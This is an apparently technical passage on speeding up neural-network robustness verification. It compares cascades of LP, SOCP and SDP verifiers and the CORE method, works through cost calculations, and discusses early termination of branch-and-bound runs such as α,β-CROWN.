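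A cascade of verifiers gives a valid guarantee only if every verifier is sound and analyses the same network. One false proof from any of them is enough to certify an input wrongly. A cascade of classifiers is a different technique that uses the answer of the first network to certify its own prediction. A small change to the input may cause another network to give a different answer. Mangal, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, found adversarial inputs for up to 88% of the samples that such a system had certified.

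Maleki and Adibi tested a cascade that runs a linear program first and an SDP on the images the linear program fails to certify. They used two digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1. The SDP alone certified 88% of images on both networks, at 329 minutes each. The linear program alone certified 42% on the network trained with a gradient penalty and 82% on the one trained with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. The cascade certified 88% on both, in 191 minutes on the first network and 59 on the second. The cascade's times equal the SDP's mean time multiplied by the share of images left over, so they look calculated rather than measured. They leave out the linear program's running time and assume that the SDP takes its mean time on the remaining images.

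Class-optimized robust evaluation (CORE), a later method from Maleki and colleagues, applies the cascade to each rival class separately. It tries a linear program, then the second-order cone program (SOCP), then the SDP, and moves to the next rival once one of them succeeds. If the SDP fails on any rival, CORE stops and leaves the image uncertified.

A cascade that passes whole inputs to a tighter verifier may solve all nine SDPs again when only one rival class remains uncertified. In one of Maleki and Adibi's examples, a loose SDP certified an image of an 8 against every rival class except the digit 2, so only that class needed the tighter SDP.

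On a digit network described the same way as the gradient-penalty network, all the cascades matched the SDP's certified accuracy of 86.15%. Staged SDP starts with fewer constraints and skips steps that barely tighten the bound.

| Method | Minutes per image | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SDP on every image | 329.0 | none |
| Input-wise, linear program then staged SDP | 168.3 | 48.8% |
| Input-wise, SOCP then staged SDP | 91.9 | 72.1% |
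| CORE | 70.6 | 78.5% |
| CORE with staged SDP | 45.1 | 86.3% |

Plain CORE takes about as long as solving two of the nine SDPs per image. The certified shares all match whole numbers of images out of 65, so the sample was probably small. The linear program certified only 12.3% of these images, compared with 42% in Maleki and Adibi's test at the same radius. This difference matters because an input-wise cascade, which runs the ordinary SDP only on images the linear program fails to certify, would save at most the certified share of the time.

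Two changes might shorten these runs further. Neither cascade starts with an attack. Running PGD first would remove the roughly 10% of images it can break, so no SDP would be run on them. CORE could also check the rival with the lowest quick bound first, so that an image it can't verify fails after one SDP rather than several. These shortcuts don't suit a user who needs the bounds themselves, for example to measure tightness, because a cascade is designed only to reach a verdict.

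### A cost calculation

In an invented example with 1,000 inputs, the attack breaks 80. Of the remaining 920, α-CROWN certifies 600, an SOCP certifies those and 200 more, and an SDP certifies all 800 and another 100.

| Stage | Seconds per input | Inputs arriving | Inputs resolved | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 1,000 | 80 | 500 |
| α-CROWN | 1 | 920 | 600 | 920 |
| SOCP | 20 | 320 | 200 | 6,400 |
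| SDP | 600 | 120 | 100 | 72,000 |

The cascade takes 79,820 seconds (about 22 hours). Running the SDP on all 1,000 inputs would take 600,000 seconds (167 hours) and certify the same 900 inputs. The last stage accounts for 90% of the cascade's time, so speeding up α-CROWN would save little time, but a middle stage that certified more inputs could save more.

A cascade takes longer than skipping its middle stages when most inputs reach the last stage. Suppose the radius is larger, the attack breaks 50 inputs, α-CROWN certifies none and the SOCP certifies 20. The four stages then take 578,450 seconds, compared with 570,500 for the attack and the SDP alone. The difference is small because the early stages are quick. If the SOCP took 200 seconds per input, the cascade would take 749,450 seconds, 31% longer than the attack and the SDP alone.

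A stage that costs t per input and resolves a share p of the inputs it receives saves time only if

p > t/T,

where T is the mean cost per input of everything after it. In the first example the SOCP resolves 62.5% of its inputs at a thirtieth of the SDP's cost, so it easily pays for itself.

Maleki and Adibi's SDP stages break this rule. The three stages use successively more constraints, take 104, 152 and 329 minutes per image, and certify 42%, 88% and 88% of images. Running all three in turn takes 231 minutes per image on average, and the paper's faster schedule takes 192, which matches the time for running only the first two. The middle stage alone certifies the same 88% in 152 minutes. Running the loosest stage first wastes time because it takes 68% as long as the middle stage but resolves only 42% of the images.

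These shares also change with the radius. Maleki and Adibi report that their cascade's mean time rose and then fell as ε grew. At intermediate radii, the linear program cannot verify many inputs, so they need a full SDP run. At larger radii, more inputs fail on an early rival class, and the cascade stops there. A pilot run should therefore use the radius of the real job. If two stages take about the same time, Maleki and Adibi recommend running the tighter one first.

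### Stopping hopeless runs

Branch and bound often spends most of its time on inputs that it never resolves. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025, *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*) ran α,β-CROWN on 500 instances from a CIFAR-100 image benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The verifier solved 361, and the other 139 took about 23 of the 24.7 GPU-hours.

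One method checks each run every 10 seconds and predicts whether it will finish within the time limit. It uses a random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees. A separate forest is trained for each checkpoint. The inputs include the first and improved incomplete bounds, the attack's margin, the number of unstable neurons, and the depth and progress of the search. The program stops a run only if the forest's confidence in a timeout exceeds 0.99.

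Early stopping cut running time by 64% on average over 11 benchmarks and three verifiers. It caught 84% of the timeouts and wrongly flagged 5% of the solvable runs that lasted beyond the first check. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, it reduced α,β-CROWN's total to 4.9 GPU-hours, and the verifier solved 360 instances, one fewer than before. On a small convolutional digit classifier, where almost every run finishes quickly, it saved only a quarter of a GPU-hour and lost 10 of 979 solved instances. Early stopping can't cause a false certificate, but it can lower certified accuracy.

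These savings leave out the compute needed for training. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs, training each model on 80% of a benchmark's instances, all run to completion. In a single job of 500 images, if 400 were run in full and the method saved 64% on the other 100, the total would fall by only about 13%. The method is better suited to a network verified repeatedly on new images.

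A simpler rule that needs no training is to estimate the number of remaining cases with the formula for choosing between bounds, then divide by the program's speed to get the remaining time. If a run needs about 2³⁰ more cases and the GPU handles 2,250 per second, the run would take more than five days to finish, so the program can stop it. The estimate assumes that every split helps equally, so it is too rough for borderline runs.

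When the total budget is fixed, the same measurements can help choose which inputs to attempt. Suppose the invented job has ten hours. The first three stages certify 800 inputs in 7,820 seconds, leaving time for 46 of the 120 remaining SDP runs. Running the SDP on 46 inputs chosen at random would certify about 38 more, and choosing the inputs that need the smallest share of their gap closed would probably do better. Spending all ten hours on the SDP would cover 60 inputs and certify about 54.
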